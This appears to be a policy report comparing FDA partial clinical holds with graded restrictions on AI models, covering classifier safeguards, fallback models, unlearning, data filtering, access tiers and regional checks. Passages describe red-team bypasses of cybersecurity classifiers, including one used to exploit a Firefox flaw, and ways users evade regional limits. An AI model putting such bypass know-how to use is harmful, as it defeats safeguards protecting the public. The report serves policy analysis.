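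Regional limits also work differently for AI. FDA's cap on zorevunersen did not apply to patients in Britain, but a US order can affect British users of an AI model because the developer can refuse requests from abroad. Such an order also affects foreigners the US government wants to help. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that allied countries need the cyber capabilities that make a model dangerous for their own defence, and recommends schemes that preserve access for their security agencies and incident responders.

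### Is there a dose of AI?

The number of requests to a model is the easiest counterpart of a drug's dose to measure. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists separate caps on the number of prompts people send to a model, calls it makes to other software, users it has and applications built on it. These caps suit harms that grow with scale, such as mass-produced misinformation. They do little when a single answer, such as a workable design for a pathogen, is enough to cause harm.

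A government could also limit what a model can do with its answers. A model that only writes text leaves a person to carry out each step, while one that can browse the web and run commands can act by itself. Length of unsupervised work is a related limit. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, proposed a scale of autonomy with five levels:

- Level 0: the system only answers direct prompts.
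- Level 1: it uses tools within a single turn, and a person confirms their use.
- Level 2: it carries out plans with several steps, with human checkpoints.
- Level 3: it works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world.
- Level 4: it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment.

Developers could raise this limit step by step, as investigators raise a dose from one cohort to the next. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends that people intervene less as an agent shows consistent and predictable behaviour. But the levels only rank systems, and there is no equivalent of the AUC to show how much more risk each level adds.

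Researchers could measure some of this. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests experiments that vary rate limits, the amount of text a model can handle at once, and its access to tools and the command line, to learn which most affects a cyber agent's abilities. The results would resemble a dose-response curve for one model and one set of tasks. A milligram of a drug is always the same amount, but these results could go out of date when someone finds a better way to use the model.

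### Proposals for graded restrictions

No AI proposal appears to cite partial clinical holds as a precedent, but several contain a similar idea. The closest comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who recommended that developers prepare five kinds of restriction for a model that proves dangerous after release: limits on users, frequency of use, capabilities or features, and use cases, and, as a last resort, a shutdown. A developer could combine them, for instance by letting only outside auditors retrain a model. The plan leaves these decisions to the developer, and O'Brien and colleagues considered the restrictions largely unenforceable on open-weight models.

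*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) identifies three factors besides permission that also affect access to a model: the resources people need to run it, how easy it is to use, and how useful it is for a given task. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running even a compressed version took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. Such costs are a bigger obstacle to casual users and poorly funded researchers than to a hostile state, so they are a poor substitute for a hold meant to stop the most capable attackers.

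Proposals for an "FDA for AI" have mostly borrowed from the later stage, when regulators approve a product for sale. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) looked at the FDA's rule that riskier and more novel products need more tests and monitoring. *Certified Safe* (2024) relied more on US aircraft certification. A regulator would authorise the training of a large model, agree on safety experiments with the developer, and then issue a "deployment card" with the legal conditions for its release. Those conditions could exclude a capability or a class of users, which would have much the same effect as a partial hold.

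Several later plans give a regulator options short of refusing a release. Under *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, much as FDA tells a sponsor in a hold letter what to fix. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) includes fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects its violations, and limits on the use of models already on the market. It would reserve those limits for extreme cases, whereas FDA often uses a partial hold as the milder option. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* is stricter about new models and would bar the public release of any model that fails a mandatory review, though this could still allow release to selected organisations.

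Under Toh and Jain's plan, regulators would sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use systems meant for learning, even anonymously. Systems for research and development would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises, and only vetted organisations could use the most advanced systems. Regulators would judge each system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record, and place it in the highest tier it reached on any of these. A model that was dangerous only in biology would therefore go into the top tier as a whole, and a student could not use it to check an essay. A partial hold on its biological functions would still allow that use.

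A narrow restriction may not cover the harm. *Policy Approaches*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, accepts that targeted limits on open-weight models may have fewer drawbacks than broad ones. But it notes that people make non-consensual intimate images with models far smaller than its 10-billion-parameter threshold for powerful models, so a rule based on that threshold would not cover those models.

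### A rule for choosing

A simple calculation helps to show when a partial hold is worth having. Let B be the benefit of the part of the model that the hold permits, F the benefit of the restricted part and H the harm of the restricted part. Leakage is restricted use that takes place in spite of a hold. Let q be the leaked share, from 0 if the hold works perfectly to 1 if it does nothing. The value of each option is then:

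- No hold: B + F − H
- Partial hold: B − qH
- Full hold: 0

Suppose that B is 100, F is 10 and H is 200, in any common unit:

| Leaked share | No hold | Partial hold | Full hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −90 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −90 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −90 | −20 | 0 |

A partial hold beats a full one if q is less than B/H, which is 0.5 here. It beats no hold if q is less than 1 − F/H, or 0.95. A leaky hold is therefore easier to justify when the rest of the model is more useful. If B were 20, a full hold would be better once leakage passed 10 percent.

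O'Brien and colleagues described two invented incidents, one leading to a partial restriction and the other to a full one. In the first, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and some users build agents that attack a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. In the second, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat another company's filters, and they obtain instructions for airborne rabies. That company considers keeping access for approved customers but decides that attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone. The responses differ partly because of H, but mostly because a restriction on users would hold in the first case and might not in the second.

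The share q has to be a share of the harm, which may be much larger than the share of requests that get through. If a classifier misses 5 percent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. If they need only one answer, q for that person is closer to 0.64 than to 0.05. On the other hand, the rule leaves out the benefit of good uses that leak. If these leaked at the same rate as harmful ones, the partial hold would be worth B − q(H − F), or 43 instead of 40 at q = 0.3.

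Stricter screening reduces leakage but also blocks some of the permitted use. With the same B and H, and invented error rates, the middle setting is best:

| Screening | Permitted use blocked | Leaked share | Value of partial hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2% | 0.4 | 18 |
| Medium | 15% | 0.1 | 65 |
| Strict | 50% | 0.05 | 40 |

The rule also assumes that the permitted part is harmless. This was false for some drugs, such as SGT-001, whose permitted low dose put the first patient in hospital. If the permitted part of a model does harm worth 50, a partial hold with 30 percent leakage is worth −10 instead of 40. A regulator that has tested only the restricted part will not know about this harm.

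### When a full hold leaks

The most doubtful assumption is that a full hold prevents all the harm. Attackers may steal the weights or use a similar model from another company or country. If r is the share of the harm that occurs this way even under a full hold, and q also includes that harm, then the full hold is worth −rH, and the partial hold is better if B is greater than (q − r)H. With r at 0.2 and q at 0.6, the full hold is worth −40 and the partial hold −20, so the partial hold is better, although it was worse when r was 0.

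*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups would take to find substitutes for a restricted model. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders take 1.43. If each group has a constant chance of success over time, about 61 percent of these attackers have a substitute after a year, compared with 50 percent of the defenders. In this case, restriction delays defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. These rates are assumptions, and Commey did not conclude that developers should release everything. Restriction can still stop less skilled attackers, who have few substitutes. Each of the four policies in the model, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, came out best under some assumptions.

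A government could give the restricted part to defenders first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race over software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit. The attacker keeps this advantage if both get a new model at once, and nothing changes if neither gets it. Giving early access to the defender alone worked best in the paper's analysis. Mozilla had this kind of head start with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

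The simple rule understates the value of a hold like this because defenders get some of F, and their patches reduce H before others get the model. But Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of AI capability from a panel of language models, so their result is more useful for explaining why order matters than for measuring how much it matters.

Their argument also depends on attackers staying a generation behind. In Commey's model, early access helps only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's rate for attackers and a six-month head start, defenders who need three months on average would succeed about 74 percent of the time, and those who need six months about 52 percent. These figures assume that the defenders' chance of finishing is also constant over time.

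A government will rarely know q in advance, but a small first release can help it estimate q. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6. With the original numbers, a partial hold is worth 40 or −20, which averages 10. If the government could learn q from a small group of users and switch to a full hold when q was 0.6, the average would rise to 20, minus the cost of the test. This works only if leakage in the small group resembles leakage after a wide release. It might not, because a group of vetted companies would probably contain few people trying to get around the hold.

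## Can one capability be blocked while the rest of a model is released?

If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can block most use of one capability, at the cost of blocking some harmless use too. If anyone can download the weights, most of the methods for doing this stop working. There are five main ones:

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves | After the weights are public |
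|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model's tendency to answer | The ability itself | Users can train it away |
| Safeguard classifier | Access to restricted answers | The ability, for anyone who gets past it | Users need not run it |
| Withheld tools | The means to act | Advice and code as text | Users can attach their own tools |
| Removing training data | Knowledge or practice the model would have gained | Whatever it can work out or look up | Survives best |
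| Unlearning | Ready recall of a subject | Often, knowledge that retraining can restore | Usually weak |

The best-documented case is from June 9, 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The two models have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic judged that without those safeguards the model could give attackers substantial help in cybersecurity and biology.

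### Refusals and withheld tools

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on dangerous requests and rewarding it for declining them, but the model keeps the knowledge it would need to answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the two models, gives results for refusal alone, with no classifiers running. Mythos 5 avoided helping with 97.09 percent of harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and it refused only 0.03 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. These tests used single requests, though, whereas a determined attacker can keep trying.

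Withholding tools limits what a model can do with its knowledge. According to Anthropic's launch post, Mythos 5 matched or beat skilled human operators at protein design when it used specialist software without human help. Without the software, it could only have given advice.

Withholding tools is a weak limit when users can supply their own. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot tested its Kimi K3.1 Pro model mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. One company's tools can therefore work with another company's model. Withholding tools makes more sense for a chat product, where the developer controls the whole service, than for an API.

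### How Fable's classifiers work

Anthropic screens Fable's cybersecurity traffic in two stages. A probe checks every exchange by reading the model's internal calculations. It passes anything suspicious to a second language model, and the system blocks or allows the conversation based on both results. Anthropic trained this system on examples of forbidden exchanges and on simulated attacks, with extra weight on long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

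The system probably uses two stages to save computation. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, 100,000 of them harmful, and the probe flags 99.5 percent of the harmful requests and 5 percent of the rest. The second model then has to check only about 5.1 million requests. If it confirms 99.5 percent of the harmful requests it checks and wrongly confirms 20 percent of the harmless ones, the whole system catches 99 percent of all harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of all harmless ones.

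At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. In the API, the default was a refusal with a reason, but developers could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer.

Anthropic also restricted some work on building frontier AI models, at first without telling users. It explained that people can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so these take longer to get right, while invisible ones could be narrower and ready sooner (quoted in Willison, 2026). Within days Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off, apologised and made the restriction visible. Hidden limits would be a particular problem in a government hold, because users could not contest a restriction they did not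 know about.

### What remains after a request is rerouted

Rerouting does not reduce a capability to zero. It lowers it to the level of the fallback model, so it resembles a dose cap more than the removal of a drug from a study arm. Anthropic's tests of the two models without safeguards show how much this takes away:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known software flaws from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
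| Finding a flaw and gaining at least some control over a program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Steps completed towards a full attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Writing a complete working attack on Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Fable users therefore lost mainly help with turning flaws into working attacks, called exploits. They lost little help with reproducing known flaws, because Opus 4.8 did that almost as well. The cap is sensibly placed because it withholds most of what was new and dangerous about the model. But the Firefox test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so 88.4 percent is not the success rate to expect against a real user's browser.

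The choice of fallback matters more as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the later versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still differ in their safeguards. Most Claude applications still send Fable's flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

Anthropic had a still newer model, Opus 5.5, but without safeguards it scored 67.6 percent on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. That was higher than the previous Mythos, version 5.1 (61.7 percent), but lower than Mythos 5.2 (76.3 percent). An unrestricted Opus 5.5 would therefore give flagged users much of the capability the block is meant to withhold. But if the fallback stays at Opus 4.8, the gap between what approved and ordinary users can access will widen with each release.

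### How often does the block fail?

In one of Anthropic's tests of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3 percent), after an average of 27 turns out of a maximum of 300. The earlier turns were presumably preparation, since Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on its cybersecurity tests with the block on. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in these tests.

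Results against deliberate attempts to bypass the safeguards are more mixed. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. No one found a universal bypass, which would unlock most or all restricted cyber tasks, but two participants succeeded on particular tasks, both fairly simple. An automated attacker completed 5 percent of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

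The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got further, obtaining answers to single questions about cyberattacks within hours. After about two more days, its staff could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not to complete long tasks reliably. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic worked with, adapted an earlier bypass over five days and then used Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards to exploit a Firefox flaw.

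Skilled attackers could therefore get past the block in places, but their bypasses took time and often worked for only one kind of task. The competition probably made the safeguards look somewhat stronger than they were, because participants had no API access and could not run highly automated attacks. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts. It planned to watch for new bypasses and repair the classifiers quickly, and it required all Fable traffic to be stored for 30 days partly for this purpose.

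Unlike a 25 mg dose cap, a classifier may need frequent repair because people keep testing it. A partial hold that relied on a classifier would have to cover maintenance and monitoring as well as performance on the day of release.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier can produce many more false alarms than correct ones if harmful requests are rare. Take the 100 million requests again, with 0.1 percent of them harmful and a classifier that catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

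| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 harmful requests | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9 million harmless requests | 999,000 | 98,901,000 |

Only about 9 percent of the blocked requests are harmful. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, that share would fall to about 1 percent, even with an equally accurate classifier.

Stricter screening stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose the developer adjusts the classifier to catch 99.9 percent of harmful requests, and it now wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. It misses 100 harmful requests instead of 1,000 but blocks almost 4 million more harmless ones, or about 4,400 for each extra harmful request it stops. This might be worthwhile to prevent help with a biological weapon, but hardly to prevent help with vandalising a website.

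Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. The margin limits the harm from some bypasses, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At the end of June, the company added another classifier to resolve the government's concerns, and this increased the number of harmless coding requests that were flagged.

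At launch, fewer than 5 percent of Fable sessions involved a fallback. That figure includes correct blocks and counts whole sessions, so it is not the false-alarm rate per request. If each harmless request had an independent 1 percent chance of being flagged, a session of 20 requests would have an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Fable's false-alarm rate per request was therefore probably below 1 percent, unless most sessions were very short or the false alarms were concentrated among a few users.

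The fallbacks were probably concentrated among certain users to some extent. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that Fable's safeguards sent his routine work, including responding to break-ins and basic forensic analysis, to Opus 4.8. An average across all users hides this, since someone who investigates cyberattacks may see fallbacks constantly while someone who uses Fable to edit essays may never see one.

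Rerouting makes each false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. It can still reduce performance on permitted work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version, reports that Fable scored 55.8 percent on a coding test and the less restricted Mythos scored 60.9 percent. Safeguards probably explain at least part of the difference, since both use the same underlying model. On a scientific research test of version 5.2, they scored almost the same, at 74.6 and 75.3 percent.

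### Skills that attackers and defenders share

Better classifiers can reduce false alarms, but developers would still have to decide how to handle requests that are useful to both defenders and attackers. If a company repairing its software and a criminal attacking it send a model the same request, even a perfect classifier could not tell from the request alone which of them sent it.

Anthropic first blocked requests to find or exploit software flaws. With Fable 5.1, it allowed users to look for flaws in source code, the code programmers write. It continued to reroute requests to write exploits, test a system by attacking it, or search for flaws in binaries, the compiled files that computers run. Claude Code users could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

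Some of that improvement came from the new rule rather than from a more accurate classifier. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was more capable in cybersecurity than its predecessor, and Fable 5.1's safeguards still triggered more often than those on Opus 5.

The new line makes some sense, because a company usually has the source code of its own products, while an outsider may have only the binaries. Opus 4.8 was also close to Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, so allowing that work gives users less new capability than allowing exploits would. But attackers can also read the source code of open-source software, and defenders sometimes need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious or to check that a repair works. These defenders can apply for fewer restrictions, but the decision then depends on judging the applicant rather than the request.

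Blocking one capability is harder still in biology, because beneficial and dangerous work can require the same skills. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Mythos 5 also did well at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

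Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, which was quicker than working out exactly which ones to block. It said the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. The FDA made a similar choice when it closed all of Celgene's DLBCL-001 trial to new patients, although only some of them would have received the suspect drug combination.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Fable could then help more with questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable still could not be used for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic considers medicine and biology the area where AI could do the most good, so F, the benefit of the restricted part in the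 earlier calculation, is large here. But the change shows that a developer can start with a broad block and narrow it later, much as FDA raised the dose limit on zorevunersen.

### Removing the capability from the model

A developer that plans to publish its weights cannot rely on a classifier, so it has more reason to keep the capability out of the model. The simplest way is to remove the relevant material from the training data. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released through its own services in October 2026 before publishing the weights.

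Moonshot had noticed that its models became better at exploiting software with further training, though it had not set out to teach this. According to Maier, the company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

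Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which makes the effect unusually easy to see. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as Linux. The model received the source code, the binary and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for the earlier model and a rival as well:

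| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |

The extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts prevented 9.5 points of that rise, or about a sixth. Allowing three attempts per task may hide some of the effect, since a model that fails more often can still succeed on its last try. Even so, the released model is far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot removed the security training, but a model that is good at reading and writing code can apparently work out much of that material on its own.

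Moonshot aimed only to keep freely available models from becoming more dangerous than closed ones already were. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. That is a reasonable case for release, but the standard is relative, so if every open developer stays just behind the best closed models, the hacking ability of open models will keep rising as closed models improve.

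Filtering may work better for biology, where dangerous work depends more on specific facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models did no worse on unrelated tasks, and they resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt, for example from a search tool. They were also much smaller than K3.1 Pro, which is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and a larger model might infer more of what the filter removed.

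Filtering has to happen before or during training, so it is a poor response to a danger that testers find in a finished model. Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. A typical method trains the model to give wrong or empty answers about one subject while preserving its answers about others.

It is hard to tell whether a model has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on the remaining facts, which could not be guessed from the ones used in retraining. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

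Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a more durable method. After unlearning, they damaged a copy of the model with random noise and trained it to imitate the unlearned model's answers. The copy learned the permitted abilities but not most of the hidden ones. On simple language and arithmetic tasks, it resisted retraining as well as a model built from perfectly filtered data. The method took 60 to 80 percent as much computing as starting again, which is still a lot for correcting a large model.

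### What a partial hold can achieve with open weights

Publishing a model's weights lets people run it without the safeguards around it. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with the company's filter active, and then on another company's servers with no such filter. Anyone who runs the model privately can also leave the filter out. Forkast adds that users can run the model offline, where nobody else can monitor it.

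Open models also limit how long blocking a capability in a closed model is useful. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that AISI ran 70 tests of narrow cybersecurity skills and found that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the four-to-seven-month gap held, open models would match Mythos 5's June 2026 skills between October 2026 and January 2027. The gap was somewhat longer for tasks that require many steps.

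A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to fix software. But the block on Fable becomes less useful once attackers can get similar help from a model they control. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI described the growing cyber abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

A government that wanted to hold back only the hacking ability of an open-weight model could act before the weights were published. It could ask the developer for the comparison Moonshot made, with and without the restricted training data, and have testers try to retrain the ability into the model. If the testers succeeded cheaply, the government could delay publication of the weights and still let the developer offer the model through its own servers. This partial hold on the form of release would be much easier to check than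 a hold on a capability.

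## Can access to a model be limited by type of user or by region?

A developer that hosts its own model can give different users different versions of it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for cybersecurity. Many developers also set limits by country, but these are easier to evade, because an account and an internet connection reveal little about the person using them.

### How an access tier works

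An access tier resembles the entry criteria in a trial protocol, except that a developer has to judge applicants mostly from documents. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the present route to its Mythos models for security work, which has three tiers:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
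| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| People covered | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants first prove who they are. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work, and those seeking either of the two higher tiers must provide evidence of it. A firm that tests clients' defences can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work.

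The terms limit what approved users may do. Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, and a security firm needs separate permission to work for clients. Those clients may receive a finished report but may not send requests to the model themselves. Organisations must also attest that they have certain security controls, which for Red Team Access include background checks and company-controlled devices, though an attestation gives less assurance than an inspection would.

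Anthropic stores exchanges with Mythos for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Amazon's cloud service for AI models, Bedrock, does not yet support human review of automated warnings, so most organisations cannot use the programme there. But customers already exempt from data storage can stay exempt, which leaves less evidence if one of their accounts is misused.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days. A drug sponsor has more protection, because the FDA must explain a hold in writing and answer the sponsor's complete response within 30 days.

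### Who got in

Anthropic initially chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on April 7, gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

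In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had access. The application route replaced hand-picking on October 6, and Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier.

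OpenAI took applications for access from the start. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals, and in April began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for objective criteria because the company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June the company also had partnerships with ENISA and with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

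The programme, now part of OpenAI's Daybreak security suite, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence and Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as writing exploits. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and need a paid plan and a physical security key. Companies go through a business check, and those approved for Red must use a single company login. By default, API access to the most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, works only from network addresses the company has registered.

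OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes an unusually clear measure of the gap between the tiers. OpenAI sent its models requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login, and counted how many they completed:

| Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

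Blue removed the separate screening system, but the model still refused almost everything on this list because of its training. A Red account is therefore worth far more to a thief than a Blue one. Blue may still be useful to its users, who mostly need help with less dangerous work.

OpenAI has also changed which tiers get fewer refusals as its models improved. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra only Red users do, and Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else.

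### What the early users achieved

By May 22, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its first update on Glasswing gives the numbers at each step:

| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
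| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Only 14 percent of the reported flaws had been repaired. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic argued that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, and that most reports were still within the usual 90-day period for repairs. Both points are reasonable, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

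A head start does little to help defenders if they cannot fix the flaws they find. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on October 8 that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It announced free scans for open-source projects and on-site engineers for operators of critical infrastructure. These figures do not measure how many attacks the programme prevented, and some partners would have found some of the same flaws with publicly available models.

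### How developers enforce regional limits

Developers can check a customer's country in four main ways. A billing address shows where the payer is registered. A network address shows roughly where a connection joins the public internet. Ownership rules are based on who controls a company. Since September 2025, for example, Anthropic has barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 percent owned by firms based in unsupported regions such as China. A cloud provider can also restrict which customer accounts may use a model and in which data centres it runs.

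People can get around these checks, sometimes innocently. They can share an account, buy access from a reseller, use another company's app that has the model built in, or use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server elsewhere.

| | Billing address | Network location | Company ownership | Cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | Unaffected | Shows the VPN's server | Unaffected | Mostly unaffected |
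| Reseller | Shows the reseller | Often shows the reseller's server | Shows the reseller's owners | Shows the reseller |
| Shared account | Shows the account holder | May expose the other user | Shows the holder's owners | Shows the account holder |
| Embedded service | Shows the app's maker | Shows the app's server | Shows the maker's owners | Shows the app's maker |

A VPN defeats only one check, so a developer that combines several can still catch a mismatch. Resellers and embedded services are a bigger problem because they can satisfy all four checks while hiding the actual user. This helps explain why OpenAI bans Daybreak users from reselling access, relaying requests or building the service into products for customers. Security firms can join a separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that model access in this programme stays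 with the partner. The developer then relies on the partner to know its customers.

A model can also run in a different place from its user. OpenAI does not offer processing in the United Arab Emirates for GPT-6.1 Terra, but it says this does not depend on the user's physical location. A rule that limits which data centres can run a model therefore does not necessarily limit who can use it.

### Location and nationality

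Billing address, network location and company ownership do not establish a user's nationality. A Canadian engineer at an American company's office in Texas would pass all three checks for a model limited to US nationals, while an American working from Berlin might fail the network check.

A cloud provider can ask about nationality directly. Amazon's GovCloud, built for sensitive US government work, requires the main account holder to be a US citizen or permanent resident. But the customer decides who else may use the account, so the customer would have to check those users itself.

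Ordinary identity checks may not establish a user's nationality either. Anthropic accepts a passport, which shows nationality, but it also accepts a driver's licence, which in the United States generally does not. When an organisation applies, Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person applying, and an administrator can then add colleagues. To obey an order based on nationality, like the US one of June 2026, a developer would need to collect citizenship records for every user or shut out many people whom the order allowed to keep using the model.

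### Grok's image editing

A dispute over Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, tested limits by both type of user and region. Grok is built into X, Musk's social network. In early January 2026, people were using Grok to edit photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, and regulators in several countries objected.

On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate and edit images through Grok's public account. Free users could still edit images with another button on X and in the Grok app. The British government called the change insulting to victims because it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Within two days, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12.

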